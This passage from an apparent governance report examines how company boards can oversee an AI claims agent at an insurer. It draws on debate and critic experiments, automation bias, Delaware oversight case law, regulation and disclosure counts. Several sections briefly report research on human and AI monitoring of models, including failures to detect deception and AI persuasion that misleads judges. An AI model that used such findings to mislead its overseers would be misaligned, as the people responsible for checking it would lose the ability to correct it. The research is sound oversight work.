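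Liu and colleagues also found that people were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so some of this gap may be because some stories were harder than others. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the time for the rest. This is consistent with the case for sending somebody to look at the cars, though it doesn't prove that attention to physical evidence improves judgement.

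An accuracy of 58% wouldn't be good enough for the insurer. In the earlier example of 100 proposals, 10 of them unsound, a board that judged both kinds correctly 58% of the time would avoid $29 million in losses but forgo $38 million in gains, so it would do better to approve everything. At 88%, it would be about $33 million better off than if it approved everything. It would break even at roughly 64%. These figures probably overstate how often lay directors would refuse proposals, because the judges in most of the experiments chose between two answers without any strong reason to favour one. Directors who expect most proposals to be sound would refuse fewer of them, both sound and unsound.

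A board's decision also differs from a reading test. Each of Khan and colleagues' questions had one right answer, all the evidence was in a short story, and both debaters had read it. At the insurer, management holds most of the evidence and can decide what to show. The right answer might be to approve the agent with a $2,000 cap, and nobody may know for a year whether that was wise. The judges also had no reason to fear offending a debater, whereas a director who sides against the chief executive has to work with that person afterwards. But directors have options that the judges lacked, such as postponing the decision for a month and sending an assessor to a garage.

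### People who check algorithms

Having a handler review the agent's recommendation on each claim above $5,000 may not spare the directors from judging the agent themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on this kind of human review. He argued that people are unable to do the checking these policies require, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms.

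*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made decisions about defendants awaiting trial. Showing them an algorithm's risk score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity. The book also describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

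Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The insurer's handlers could easily face the first problem, because they might be able to approve a recommendation with one click but have to write a paragraph of reasons to reject it.

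Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people questions on which an AI model was unsure, along with its two most likely answers and short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's. They improved by 17 points where the model's suggestions were right, and by 5 points, which was not statistically significant, where the model was wrong. Breaking the questions into smaller parts helped with several kinds of task but did not help people detect deception.

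People can sometimes catch an AI's mistakes, though. Recchia and colleagues read 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model had first chosen the wrong one. In 40 of them, the person had got the model to contradict itself, combined what they learned from several lines of questioning, or both. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The teams tended to do better than either when the people alone were more accurate than the AI. A handler who knows local garages may well be more accurate than the agent, but a newly hired one who has only the agent's summary probably isn't.

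The board can find out which is true at the insurer. Internal auditors could slip 50 wrong recommendations into the claims that handlers review over a month and count how many they reject. If the handlers reject 45, their review is a useful safeguard, but if they reject 10, the directors should treat large claims as if the agent were deciding them. Handlers might also do better if they recorded their own view of each claim before seeing the agent's, because they would be less likely to anchor on it.

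### A paid opponent or a second opinion

A board that wants to hear both sides could pay somebody to argue against deployment. There seems to be no good study of boards that have done this, so the debate experiments are the nearest evidence. The opponent would need full access to the evidence and a way to prove that a quotation was real, as Khan and colleagues' debaters had. Somebody who received only the board papers could do little more than question their wording.

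The insurer might pay a fraud investigator $30,000 to spend two weeks making the best honest case against the agent, with access to its logs and the results of every trial. If this raised the chance of preventing a $5 million loss by just 0.6 percentage points, it would cover the fee, as long as it didn't also frighten the board out of good projects. An objection alone is no evidence against the agent, because the investigator is hired to object, so the directors should look at what the investigator found. If two weeks of full access produce only general worries about AI, that is mild evidence in the agent's favour.

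A reviewer's verdict is more informative to the board when the reviewer is free to agree. Elasky and colleagues tested critics of this kind on programming and logic problems, with AI models in all the roles. A critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of models. In those pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. These findings are promising but may not generalise, because the study tested only five pairs and had no human judges.

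This suggests that one good written opinion might give the insurer most of what a staged debate would, at lower cost. The directors would still have to test some of the opinion's claims. For example, if the reviewer says that the agent accepts forged estimates, the directors can ask for a trial to see whether it approves one, which would also settle the question if the head of claims disagrees.

The chair can also reduce the influence of style by giving both sides the same number of pages, asking them to write in plain language, and changing which side speaks first from one proposal to the next. Collecting written votes before the directors talk to each other may help too. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussing a debate after reading it did not make judges more accurate (63% before the discussion, 62% after). Accuracy was highest when independent votes were combined, with more weight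 given to more confident judges. Groups that voted this way were right 46% of the time before reading the debate and 65% after. If nine directors were each right 58% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a simple majority would be right about 69% of the time. Real directors read the same papers and would often make the same mistake, so the gain would be smaller. Discussion is still worthwhile for other reasons, such as letting directors suggest a lower cap.

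### When directors ask an AI

Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that some directors use AI to challenge their thinking. One, at a company that makes many acquisitions, asks an AI to argue against every deal, and a chief executive has one play an activist investor. Lloyds Banking Group was the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 index to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. The agent helps plan agendas and analyse papers before meetings. A governance executive told Birchall that a director she had known for years had started asking questions the director would never have asked before.

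Jørgensen and Heide's view that AI can narrow the information gap is plausible as far as reading goes. A lay director with 300 pages to read could ask an AI where the 98% accuracy figure comes from, how many of the test claims were false, and which trials the paper leaves out. The director can check the first two answers in the paper and put the third question to the head of claims.

Asking the AI whether the claims agent is sound is riskier, because the directors can't check its answer. Mark Freebairn, who leads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, asked Birchall how anyone could test whether an algorithm's advice to a director is right. He also worries about groupthink if directors rely heavily on a tool few of them understand.

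An AI tool that a director uses to question a board paper can be convincing when it is wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. Khan and colleagues, who used AI models as judges, found that selecting more persuasive arguments made the judges less accurate when they heard from a single AI adviser, but more accurate when they heard both sides of a debate. A director would therefore do better to ask the tool for the strongest case on each side, with page references, than for a recommendation.

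Asking several AI models offers limited protection because they can make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined panels of models that graded other models' answers. On one test, the correlation between the errors of copies of the same model was between 0.94 and 0.97 for one family and about 0.7 for another, where 1 means they always erred together. Panels that mixed families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. If the directors' assistant and the claims agent use the same underlying model, a forged estimate that gets past one may well get past the other.

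Directors who use AI to challenge management should also consider whether management has the same tool. At Lloyds, executives and directors both use the board's agent. Birchall reports that some executives elsewhere are experimenting with digital replicas of colleagues to rehearse difficult boardroom discussions. The head of claims could revise a paper until a replica of the audit committee's chair stopped objecting. The objections might lead to better tests and improve the agent under review, or they might only improve the paper. Directors should therefore choose the tool themselves, keep their questions private, and still ask for evidence that rewriting can't change, such as inspection results.

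A partial answer to Freebairn's question is to give the AI a track record, using the earlier test of whether old board papers contained a warning. The insurer could mix the papers for ten failed projects with those for ten successful ones and ask the tool to pick out the ten failures. If it found eight, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. Few companies have ten failed AI agents to learn from, so most would have to use older software projects, and a tool that can identify a failing payroll system may still miss a claims agent that pays for nonexistent damage.

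## What the law asks of directors who rely on others

The insurer's directors will be relying on somebody else's work, whoever they believe about the doctored estimates. Company law generally allows this, within limits. How strict those limits are may affect whether directors have a reason to find out if the claims agent works, or only a reason to keep good minutes of their meetings.

Suppose the insurer, like many large US companies, is a Delaware corporation. Its directors owe the company a duty of care, which mainly requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which includes acting in good faith. Delaware directors very rarely pay damages for carelessness, but they can be liable for damages if they act in bad faith.

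### Approving what nobody has examined

The best-known case on uninformed approval is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran Trans Union, told his board at a meeting that he had found a buyer for the company. The directors approved the sale after two hours, relying only on his description of the deal, according to the law review note *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*. Delaware's Supreme Court held them personally liable for gross negligence.

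The Trans Union directors argued that the law entitled them to rely on their chief executive, Van Gorkom. Section 141(e) of Delaware's company statute says that directors are "fully protected" when they reasonably rely in good faith on experts or the company's own officers (a phrase discussed in Uebler, 2020, *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*). *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) lists three conditions for relying on an expert. Directors must believe that the advice is within the expert's competence, the expert must have been chosen with reasonable care, and the reliance must be in good faith. The Trans Union directors lost their argument because Van Gorkom hadn't studied the company's value either, and they could have discovered that by asking him.

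These conditions suit the insurer's problem fairly well. The directors could safely rely on loss adjusters about whether a car was damaged, but not about whether the agent can reach a second bank account. If the head of claims says the agent detects forgeries, a director should ask what that claim is based on. If it came from the vendor, the directors are relying on a salesperson. An auditor whom the agent's sponsor picked after two others had refused a clean opinion would also be a weak basis for the defence. Even careful directors may not be fully protected, since Skadden (2014) warned that the *Rural Metro* decision had exposed a gap in the defence.

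However, directors now face almost no risk of paying damages for breaching the duty of care. *Van Gorkom* is the one case in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay for such a breach, according to Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*. Directors' insurance premiums then rose sharply, and the legislature responded by letting companies adopt charter provisions that eliminate these damages, which are now standard. A director who approved the claims agent after a careless five-minute review would almost certainly owe the company nothing.

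### The duty to hear bad news

Charter provisions can't excuse bad faith, so shareholders who want to recover a company's losses from its directors usually have to allege bad faith. They often do so through a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 Delaware case, which alleges either that the directors never set up a system for reporting important risks to the board or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. In both cases, the directors must have known they were failing in their duty. Delaware judges have repeatedly said that this may be the hardest claim to win in corporate law.

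One claim that survived concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. According to Strine (2019) in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the shareholder alleged that managers knew of five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, but that none of them appeared in the board's minutes. The only food-safety item in the minutes before the recall was allegedly an executive's report that an outside sanitation audit had gone well.

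Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Its directors argued that the company followed food regulations, had safety manuals and commissioned audits. Strine, writing for Delaware's Supreme Court, answered that this was evidence about the managers but didn't suggest that the board had tried to keep itself informed. He emphasised that the court was asking whether the directors had made an effort, not whether a reporting system had been effective.

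The insurer's board could be in a similar position if it received the vendor's clean security certificate every year but never saw how many customers complained about the agent.

In 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, the board approved the aircraft's development in August 2011. Three people at the meeting said no director asked whether fitting larger engines to an old design was safe. The board let the chief executive settle the final specifications without coming back to it. Boeing later added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. In 2016, the company changed MCAS so that a signal from a single sensor could activate it at low speeds. The aircraft had changed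 considerably since the board approved it, as an AI agent can.

Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss it regularly. The company's internal safety review group had no way to report to the directors, and no employee complaints about the aircraft reached them. After the first crash, the chief executive told them the fleet was safe. They accepted this even after a newspaper reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS, and they later voted to delay any investigation of their own. The second crash came the next month. Zurn let the shareholders pursue both forms of the claim against the directors.

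Both courts called the neglected risk "mission critical", meaning central to the business, though neither gave an exact test. Blue Bell sold almost nothing but ice cream, and Boeing depended on people trusting its aircraft. In both industries a failure could kill customers, and regulators set safety rules. To be mission critical, an AI agent would have to do work on which the company's survival or its main legal obligations depend, and being new or expensive would not be enough.

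Neither decision found that the directors had acted in bad faith. At this stage of a lawsuit, the judge assumes the factual allegations are true and decides only whether the case can proceed. Boeing's directors settled, and their insurers paid.

### What happened after Boeing built the channels

Boeing's board set up a committee on aircraft safety in April 2019, the month after the second crash. The settlement, signed in November 2021, required an independent safety committee and extensive safety reporting to the directors. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, about once every six weeks, and the full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) lists regular reports on defective parts, debris left inside aircraft, inexperienced workers and missing records.

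In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair and hadn't put them back. Regulators then alleged 97 instances of non-compliance at Boeing and its supplier. Shareholders sued again and spent 95 pages describing warnings the board had received.

Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. She explained that a warning counts as a red flag only if the need to act is so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. The directors must also have seen the warning, and it must point to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. For example, employees had been wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete for years, and directors learned from a 2023 report that efforts to stop this had not yet produced meaningful improvement. But managers were still trying to fix the problem, and a failed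 attempt to do so is not bad faith.

The second Boeing board heard far more about safety than the first, which had heard almost nothing. The lawsuit is probably part of the reason, since its settlement required much of this reporting. But the board had set up a safety committee soon after the second crash, and prosecutors and regulators were also pressing the company. The reports didn't prevent the accident. They may have prevented others, but the court had no reason to investigate that, because directors who make a good-faith effort to monitor a risk have done what Caremark requires.

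### When the harm is only a business risk

Zurn also distinguished business risks, on which directors have wide discretion, from breaches of the law, which they may not knowingly permit. Lawsuits over cybersecurity have failed because of this distinction. In 2022, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, after hackers broke into it and used its product to reach its customers. As Zurn summarises the reasoning, how much a company spends on preventing crimes by outsiders is a business judgement unless a law or regulation sets a requirement. The court said that an extreme case might be different. In a 2021 case about a data breach at Marriott, it held that updates to the board about security weaknesses were not red flags.

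Shareholders did better in *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), which concerned Regions Bank. Yim, Cohen and colleagues explain in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that the bank's directors allegedly let illegal practices continue for a year and a half while they planned how to replace the lost revenue. The court considered this enough to infer bad faith, even though the directors had not ignored warnings about the practices.

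Both lines of cases could apply to the insurer's claims agent, depending on which mistakes it makes. Garages that submit doctored estimates are outsiders committing a crime, so paying them is mainly a business risk. If the agent could also reject claims, wrongly refusing valid ones could break the law, because US states generally require insurers to investigate claims properly and pay valid ones promptly. Paying valid claims is also an insurer's main purpose. The table's predictions are rough because no court has ruled on an agent like this one.

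| What goes wrong | What the board did | Closest case | Would a claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garages cheat the agent out of $5 million | Never discussed the risk | SolarWinds | Probably not |
| The agent refuses thousands of valid claims | Never asked for reports on refusals | *Marchand* | Quite possibly |
| The agent refuses thousands of valid claims | Read regular reports while managers tried fixes that failed | Boeing, 2026 | Probably not |
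| The agent refuses thousands of valid claims | Knew this was illegal, but let it continue for a year to save money | Regions Bank | Quite possibly |

A board that worried only about being sued would therefore care more about wrongful refusals than about fraud. This might be good for customers, but it would leave shareholders exposed to a loss that directors could greatly reduce with a $40,000 inspection. None of the predictions depends on whether the board could tell a sound agent from an unsound one when it voted.

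No Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI by 14 May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Articles that apply Caremark to AI, such as Akerman's *Operational AI Washing*, are lawyers' predictions. The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in 2026 against a company that had misrepresented its AI as a working product, but that was a fraud case, not an oversight case (Bloomberg Government, *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case*, 2026).

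Other kinds of oversight claims still survive motions to dismiss. One, from September 2025, concerned compliance at the drug company Teligent (Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026)). Another concerned ignored warnings of sexual misconduct at work (Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026)). Trials are much rarer. An $8 billion claim by Meta's shareholders went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first Caremark claim involving a public company's director to do so, according to an article on CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled on the second day.

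### Australian directors must read the accounts themselves

Australian law can penalise directors for carelessness. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the corporate regulator sued the directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, over 2007 accounts that wrongly classed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors had relied on the finance staff and the outside auditor, who had also missed the error.

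Justice John Middleton of the Federal Court held that the directors had breached their duty of care. They could rely on others for much of their work, but they had to read the accounts themselves, understand them at a basic level and compare them with what they already knew about the company. They knew, or should have known, that large loans were due within a year. Middleton also rejected the excuse that the board papers were too long and complicated, because a board can control how much information it receives.

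The penalties were light. The court fined the chief executive A$30,000 and banned the former finance chief from managing companies for two years. For the non-executive directors, it only made a formal declaration that they had broken the law. A public declaration may still worry a professional director more than a settlement that an insurer pays.

*Healey* doesn't require directors to understand the claims agent's model. Australian law specifically makes directors responsible for approving the accounts, but no similar provision makes them approve AI agents. But Middleton's reasoning suggests how a lay director could contribute. If the insurer's directors know that customer complaints have doubled since the launch, and they read in a paper that the agent hardly ever treats a customer wrongly, they don't need technical knowledge to see that something is wrong. A Delaware court would be unlikely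 to hold them liable for missing it, though an Australian court might well find that they had been careless.

### What supervisors and the EU expect

Financial supervisors can act before a loss occurs and without proving bad faith. APRA, whose review found boards relying too heavily on vendors' summaries, can press a bank or insurer to improve its oversight while its AI agents are still working normally. Its operational risk standard, in force since July 2025, makes the board ultimately accountable for overseeing how the company manages that risk.

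In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and many states have since issued it. Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme for its AI systems, including those that handle claims, and senior managers should be accountable for the programme to the board or a committee. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, published an opinion in August 2025 under which the board is responsible for the insurer's overall use of AI, and board members should know enough about that use and its risks.

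The insurer could satisfy much of this on paper. It can easily buy a written programme from a consultant and make a manager accountable to a committee that never asks questions. But a supervisor, unlike a shareholder, can visit the insurer, ask for the results of the last inspection of 200 claims and interview the people who carried it out. If supervisors check only that the programme exists, they will add to the ritual that Power described.

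The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that deploy "high-risk" systems, which include tools for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. These companies must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. They must stop using the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems like these.

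The Act places the duties on the company and doesn't require a board vote. It probably wouldn't treat the claims agent as high-risk, because its insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and this agent handles home and motor claims. EIOPA wrote its opinion for insurers' AI systems that fall outside the high-risk category, so the opinion would matter more to this board if the insurer operated in Europe.

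### Whether liability rewards channels or minutes

Lawyers who advise boards strongly emphasize keeping records. After the 2021 decision, Weil Gotshal (2021) suggested that, for litigation purposes, its reminder to document oversight was perhaps even more important than its reminder to carry it out. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to record, as it happens, how they engage with the risks reported to them. Wachtell Lipton (2026) describes a good-faith effort, "appropriately documented", as strong protection against liability. This is advice on avoiding and winning lawsuits, and no court has held that good records are enough on their own.

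Commentary can also get the facts of a case wrong. Yim and colleagues say some of Boeing's missing records concerned the removal of data from public registries, but according to Zurn's court opinion, they were records of parts that workers had removed from aircraft.

The lawyers have good reason to care about records, though. Shareholders must write their complaint before they can demand evidence through the courts. In 2025, Zurn confirmed that at that stage they must rely on the company records they have a right to inspect (Today's General Counsel, *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit*, 2025). Shareholders in the first Boeing case had obtained more than 44,100 documents, and Zurn inferred that any evidence in the directors' favour that was missing from them did not exist. A board that discussed safety thoroughly but kept no notes could therefore look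 as if it had never discussed it.

Those documents also included directors' emails, which helped show that the directors knew the board had fallen short. In March 2025, Delaware narrowed the records shareholders can usually inspect, mostly to formal ones such as minutes and board papers. Companies can therefore largely decide which account of a meeting a future plaintiff will read.

But a board can't easily satisfy the courts with words alone. In 2021, Boeing's directors pointed to slides that called safety an "enduring value", and Zurn gave these little weight because the board had not discussed the safety of the aircraft in substance. The record that protected the directors in 2026 showed a committee that met 23 times and read detailed reports. Producing a record like that purely for show would take a lot of work, and the directors would probably learn something about the subject along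 the way. Delaware has also extended the oversight duty to officers, so a head of claims senior enough to count as an officer could be sued for hiding a serious problem from the board.

The court's treatment of vague reports creates a less welcome incentive. Boeing's workers had kept no record of removing the door plug's bolts. Before the accident, reports to the board had mentioned investigation letters and formal compliance actions from the regulator, and the shareholders argued that these were warnings about missing removal records. Zurn rejected this because the shareholders had not shown that the directors knew what the letters and actions were about. Precise reports could have exposed the directors to more legal risk than the vague ones did. Zurn clearly didn't intend to reward vagueness, since she warned against turning thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. But an executive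 who drafts board papers might still learn to leave out detail.

Delaware law gives boards a strong reason to set up channels for bad news about their most important legal risks. It gives them a weaker reason to make sure the news is specific, and almost no financial reason to examine an AI agent before approving it. The insurer's directors could partly correct this by deciding in advance what a report must contain. A report on wrongful refusals might have to state which rule the agent broke, how many customers it affected, and the date the agent will stop if nobody has fixed the problem. Such a report would make it harder for the directors to claim later that they hadn't understood, so their lawyers might advise against it.

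## What companies disclose about board oversight of AI

Shareholders who are preparing a lawsuit can demand the insurer's minutes, but most people who own its shares or buy its policies never will, so they have to judge the board by what the company publishes. US companies now publish much more about AI than they did three years ago, and several firms count these disclosures. The counts show how many companies make a particular statement about AI, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a board could tell a sound claims agent from an unsound one.

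### Proxy statements, annual reports and charters

A listed US company sends its shareholders a proxy statement before the annual meeting that explains what they will vote on, gives the directors' biographies and describes how the board oversees risk. Federal rules require the description of risk oversight but don't require it to mention AI. In 2025, 90% of S&P 500 companies also included a skills matrix, a grid showing which directors have which skills, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Annual Audit Committee Disclosure Barometer Reveals Stagnation in Key Disclosure Areas* (2025).

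A company's annual report, Form 10-K, contains its accounts and a list of risk factors. *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, a release from the business research group The Conference Board, reports that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. A published warning helps a company defend itself legally if shareholders later claim that it hid the danger. An AI risk factor therefore shows that somebody thought about AI when drafting the report, but that person may have been a lawyer rather than a director.

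A board sets out each committee's duties in a charter. The *Charter of the Audit Committee of the Board of Directors* (2026) of Infleqtion, a quantum technology company, begins with the usual duties, which cover financial reporting, the controls over it, and the outside auditor. An agent that makes payments could fall under such controls even if a charter never mentioned AI. Some charters do mention it. Morrison (2025), in *Audit Committee Oversight*, recommends the audit committee charters of UnitedHealth Group, a large health insurer, and MGM as examples of wording on AI.

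### Why the counts range from 8% to 54%

ISS-Corporate (2024), which sells governance services to companies, published an early count of disclosures about board oversight of AI. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* covers the 80 Fortune 100 companies that had filed by the end of July 2025. The Fortune 100 are the US companies with the highest revenue. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* reports a count by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. That count covers the S&P 100, a group of the largest companies in the S&P 500. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers the Russell 3000 and the S&P 500, which together include nearly every sizeable listed US company.

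| Count | Companies | Filings | What qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS-Corporate, broad | S&P 500 | Sept 2022 to Sept 2023 | Board or committee responsibility, a director with AI expertise, or an AI ethics board | About 15% |
| ISS-Corporate, narrow | S&P 500 | Sept 2022 to Sept 2023 | Explicit board or committee responsibility | 1.6% |
| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100 | 2025 | At least one committee responsible for AI | 40% |
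| Wenger | S&P 100 | 2025 | Full board or a committee responsible for AI | 54% |
| ISS | 3,048 companies | Data from January 2026 | Board-level oversight of AI | 8% |

Company size probably explains most of the difference between the last two rows. ISS found 245 companies that disclosed oversight. If these included all 54 that Glass Lewis found, only 191 of the remaining 2,948 or so disclosed any, or about 6%. The two firms may have defined oversight differently, but very large companies are far more likely to disclose some.

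The figures also depend on what each study counts as oversight. Most companies in the 15% figure qualified because a director had AI expertise, and only about eight had explicitly made the board or a committee responsible for AI. The gap between EY and Glass Lewis narrows when only committees are counted. Of the companies in Glass Lewis's 54%, 37% assigned AI to the full board, which EY's figure leaves out. The other 63% named a committee. That is about 34% of the S&P 100, compared with EY's 40% of a slightly different group.

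The date of a figure matters most. EY's figure was only 11% in 2024. People still cite old figures, however. In April 2026, *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (Hawkins, 2026) cited a "recent" report that found only 13% of S&P 500 companies had a director with AI expertise. That matches ISS-Corporate's figure from filings made at least two and a half years earlier.

A company may have an AI policy and not publish it, so ISS goes too far when it concludes that most companies are using AI in a "policy vacuum" because only 275 of the 3,048 acknowledged having a policy. The 8% figure is also almost certainly too low as an estimate of how many boards discuss AI. More than 62% of the directors in the NACD survey said their boards set aside time for it, although directors who chose to answer a survey on governance may sit on unusually attentive boards.

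### How many directors have AI experience

*Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) reports that 37% of S&P 500 companies credited at least one director with AI experience in the 2026 season, up from 11% four years earlier. Companies credited only 5% of all directors with such experience, up from 1%. The share of companies is higher because a company needs only one such director to count. If a typical board has 11 members, 5% of S&P 500 board seats is about 275, or roughly one and a half for each of the 185 companies that credited any director.

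The Conference Board reports a lower figure for AI expertise, under 3%. Its release describes its 51% figure for technology skills as a share of companies, but both of its figures are more likely shares of directors. If under 3% were a share of companies, it would contradict EY's 37%. Fortune (2025) also reported that 44% of S&P 500 directors had technology expertise, which is fairly close to 51%.

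On that reading, the remaining gap is between 3% and 5% of directors. The Conference Board used data as of December 2025, before most companies published their 2026 proxy statements. It also counted expertise, while EY counted experience, which is easier to claim. For example, an executive who oversaw the purchase of a chatbot has experience of AI but is not necessarily an expert. Different raw data is a less likely explanation, because EY took its figures from the data firm ESGAUGE, which also supplied The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition* (2025).

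A stricter definition lowers the figure further. Tufford and colleagues judged biographies against a single standard, included other developed countries, and classed 286 of 14,528 directors, or 2%, as AI experts. Among the 3,048 companies that ISS examined, 16% disclosed a director with AI skills, twice the share that disclosed board oversight of AI. Some companies apparently have a director who knows about AI but don't tell investors who on the board is responsible for it.

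The growth in disclosed AI experience also overstates how many experts boards have recruited. EY found that most of the Fortune 100 companies that added AI experience to biographies over the past year did so for sitting directors. Some of these directors had probably learned something new, since the experience EY found ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. Others may have had the experience all along. Recruitment may not speed up soon. In PwC's 2026 survey, 27% of directors rated specialised expertise, such as in AI, as very important in choosing the next board member, while 81% gave that rating to fit with the board's culture.

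*AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026) summarises a Conference Board survey of 130 governance, sustainability and citizenship executives, only 23% of whom rated their boards as highly AI literate. Two-thirds said their boards were learning about AI through discussion at regular meetings, which does not show up in a skills matrix.

### What the wording commits a committee to

Suppose the insurer writes in its proxy statement that "the audit committee oversees technology risks, including artificial intelligence". That would be true whether the committee had rejected two versions of the claims agent or had only looked at one slide listing eleven agents.

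Real disclosures can be hard to interpret. Wenger quotes the 2025 proxy statements of three large companies. At Meta, the privacy and product compliance committee oversees compliance in areas that include "artificial intelligence development and implementation". Citigroup's technology committee "reviews trends", including in AI, and reviews what management tells it about policies on generative AI. Lockheed Martin's full board has primary oversight, and three committees handle particular subjects. One of them "regularly assesses AI matters" in classified programmes, and the audit committee discussed AI in finance and accounting with senior executives and specialists.

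Lockheed's description is the most useful of the three because it makes clear which committee looks at which kind of AI. All three describe boards that receive reports, using the verbs "oversee", "review", "assess" and "engage". None of the quoted passages mentions agents, names anything a committee must approve, or describes a committee refusing or delaying a proposal or attaching a condition to it.

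These are only three companies, and they wrote the passages before agents were as common as they are now. The larger counts from EY, Glass Lewis and ISS cover oversight, policies and skills, but not how many companies disclosed an approval or a refusal. There seems to be no published count of 2026 proxy statements that mention board decisions on AI agents.

Companies use stronger verbs when a committee has a decision to make. US law requires the audit committee to approve the outside auditor's services in advance, and the proxy statement must describe the policy for doing so. The insurer could easily describe its approval of AI agents in the same way. For example, it could say that the committee must approve any agent that can pay out more than $250,000 a day, that the risk officer may approve agents with lower limits, and that every approval lapses after six months.

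EY found that companies disclose less about AI oversight when the audit committee is responsible for it. When another committee is responsible, such as a technology or governance committee, companies tend to describe its focus in more detail, and more of these committees have the duty written into their charters. EY doesn't say how large either difference is. The finding matters because the audit committee is the single most common choice, disclosed by 21% of the companies, although 25% disclosed oversight by some other committee.

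Differences in what committees disclose don't show that moving AI to another committee would improve oversight. A company may give AI to a technology committee because AI is central to its business, and such a company would have more to disclose whichever committee was responsible. Companies also disclose little about their audit committees' ordinary work. The Center for Audit Quality found that 38% of S&P 500 companies disclosed that they evaluate the outside auditor every year. Overseeing the auditor is one of the audit committee's main legal duties, so many of the other companies surely do this evaluation without disclosing it.

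Still, if the insurer's charter doesn't mention AI, no one has to put the claims agent on the agenda when the committee is short of time, and the next chair may not know that the committee was meant to monitor the agent.

### What investors ask for and how they vote

EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI* reports that investors want a clearer view of how boards oversee AI and learn about it. It draws on interviews EY held in late 2025 with people responsible for shareholder voting and engagement at institutions managing $55 trillion. A summary by the Society for Corporate Governance, *Meeting Investor Expectations on AI* (2026), lists committee responsibilities, reporting by management and director education among the things companies could disclose. It adds that investors want skills matrices to be more specific about technology.

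In a 2024 survey by Glass Lewis, 65% of US investors thought all companies should clearly disclose how the board oversees AI, and 49% thought a charter or similar document should set out this duty. InvestorDaily's *Investors push boards toward stronger AI accountability* describes an ISS survey in which nearly all investors supported disclosure of board oversight. Respondents disagreed more about frameworks for assessing AI risk. Among investors, 58% thought companies that use AI heavily should now apply one, while 84% of non-investors thought it was probably too early for most companies to disclose theirs.

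In December 2025, a committee that advises the Securities and Exchange Commission on investors' interests recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how the board oversees its deployment, and report its material effects on operations and consumers. Wenger notes that this is only a recommendation. If the Commission adopted it, the disclosure about board oversight would come closest to addressing the insurer's problem, though companies could still respond with the sentence about technology risks.

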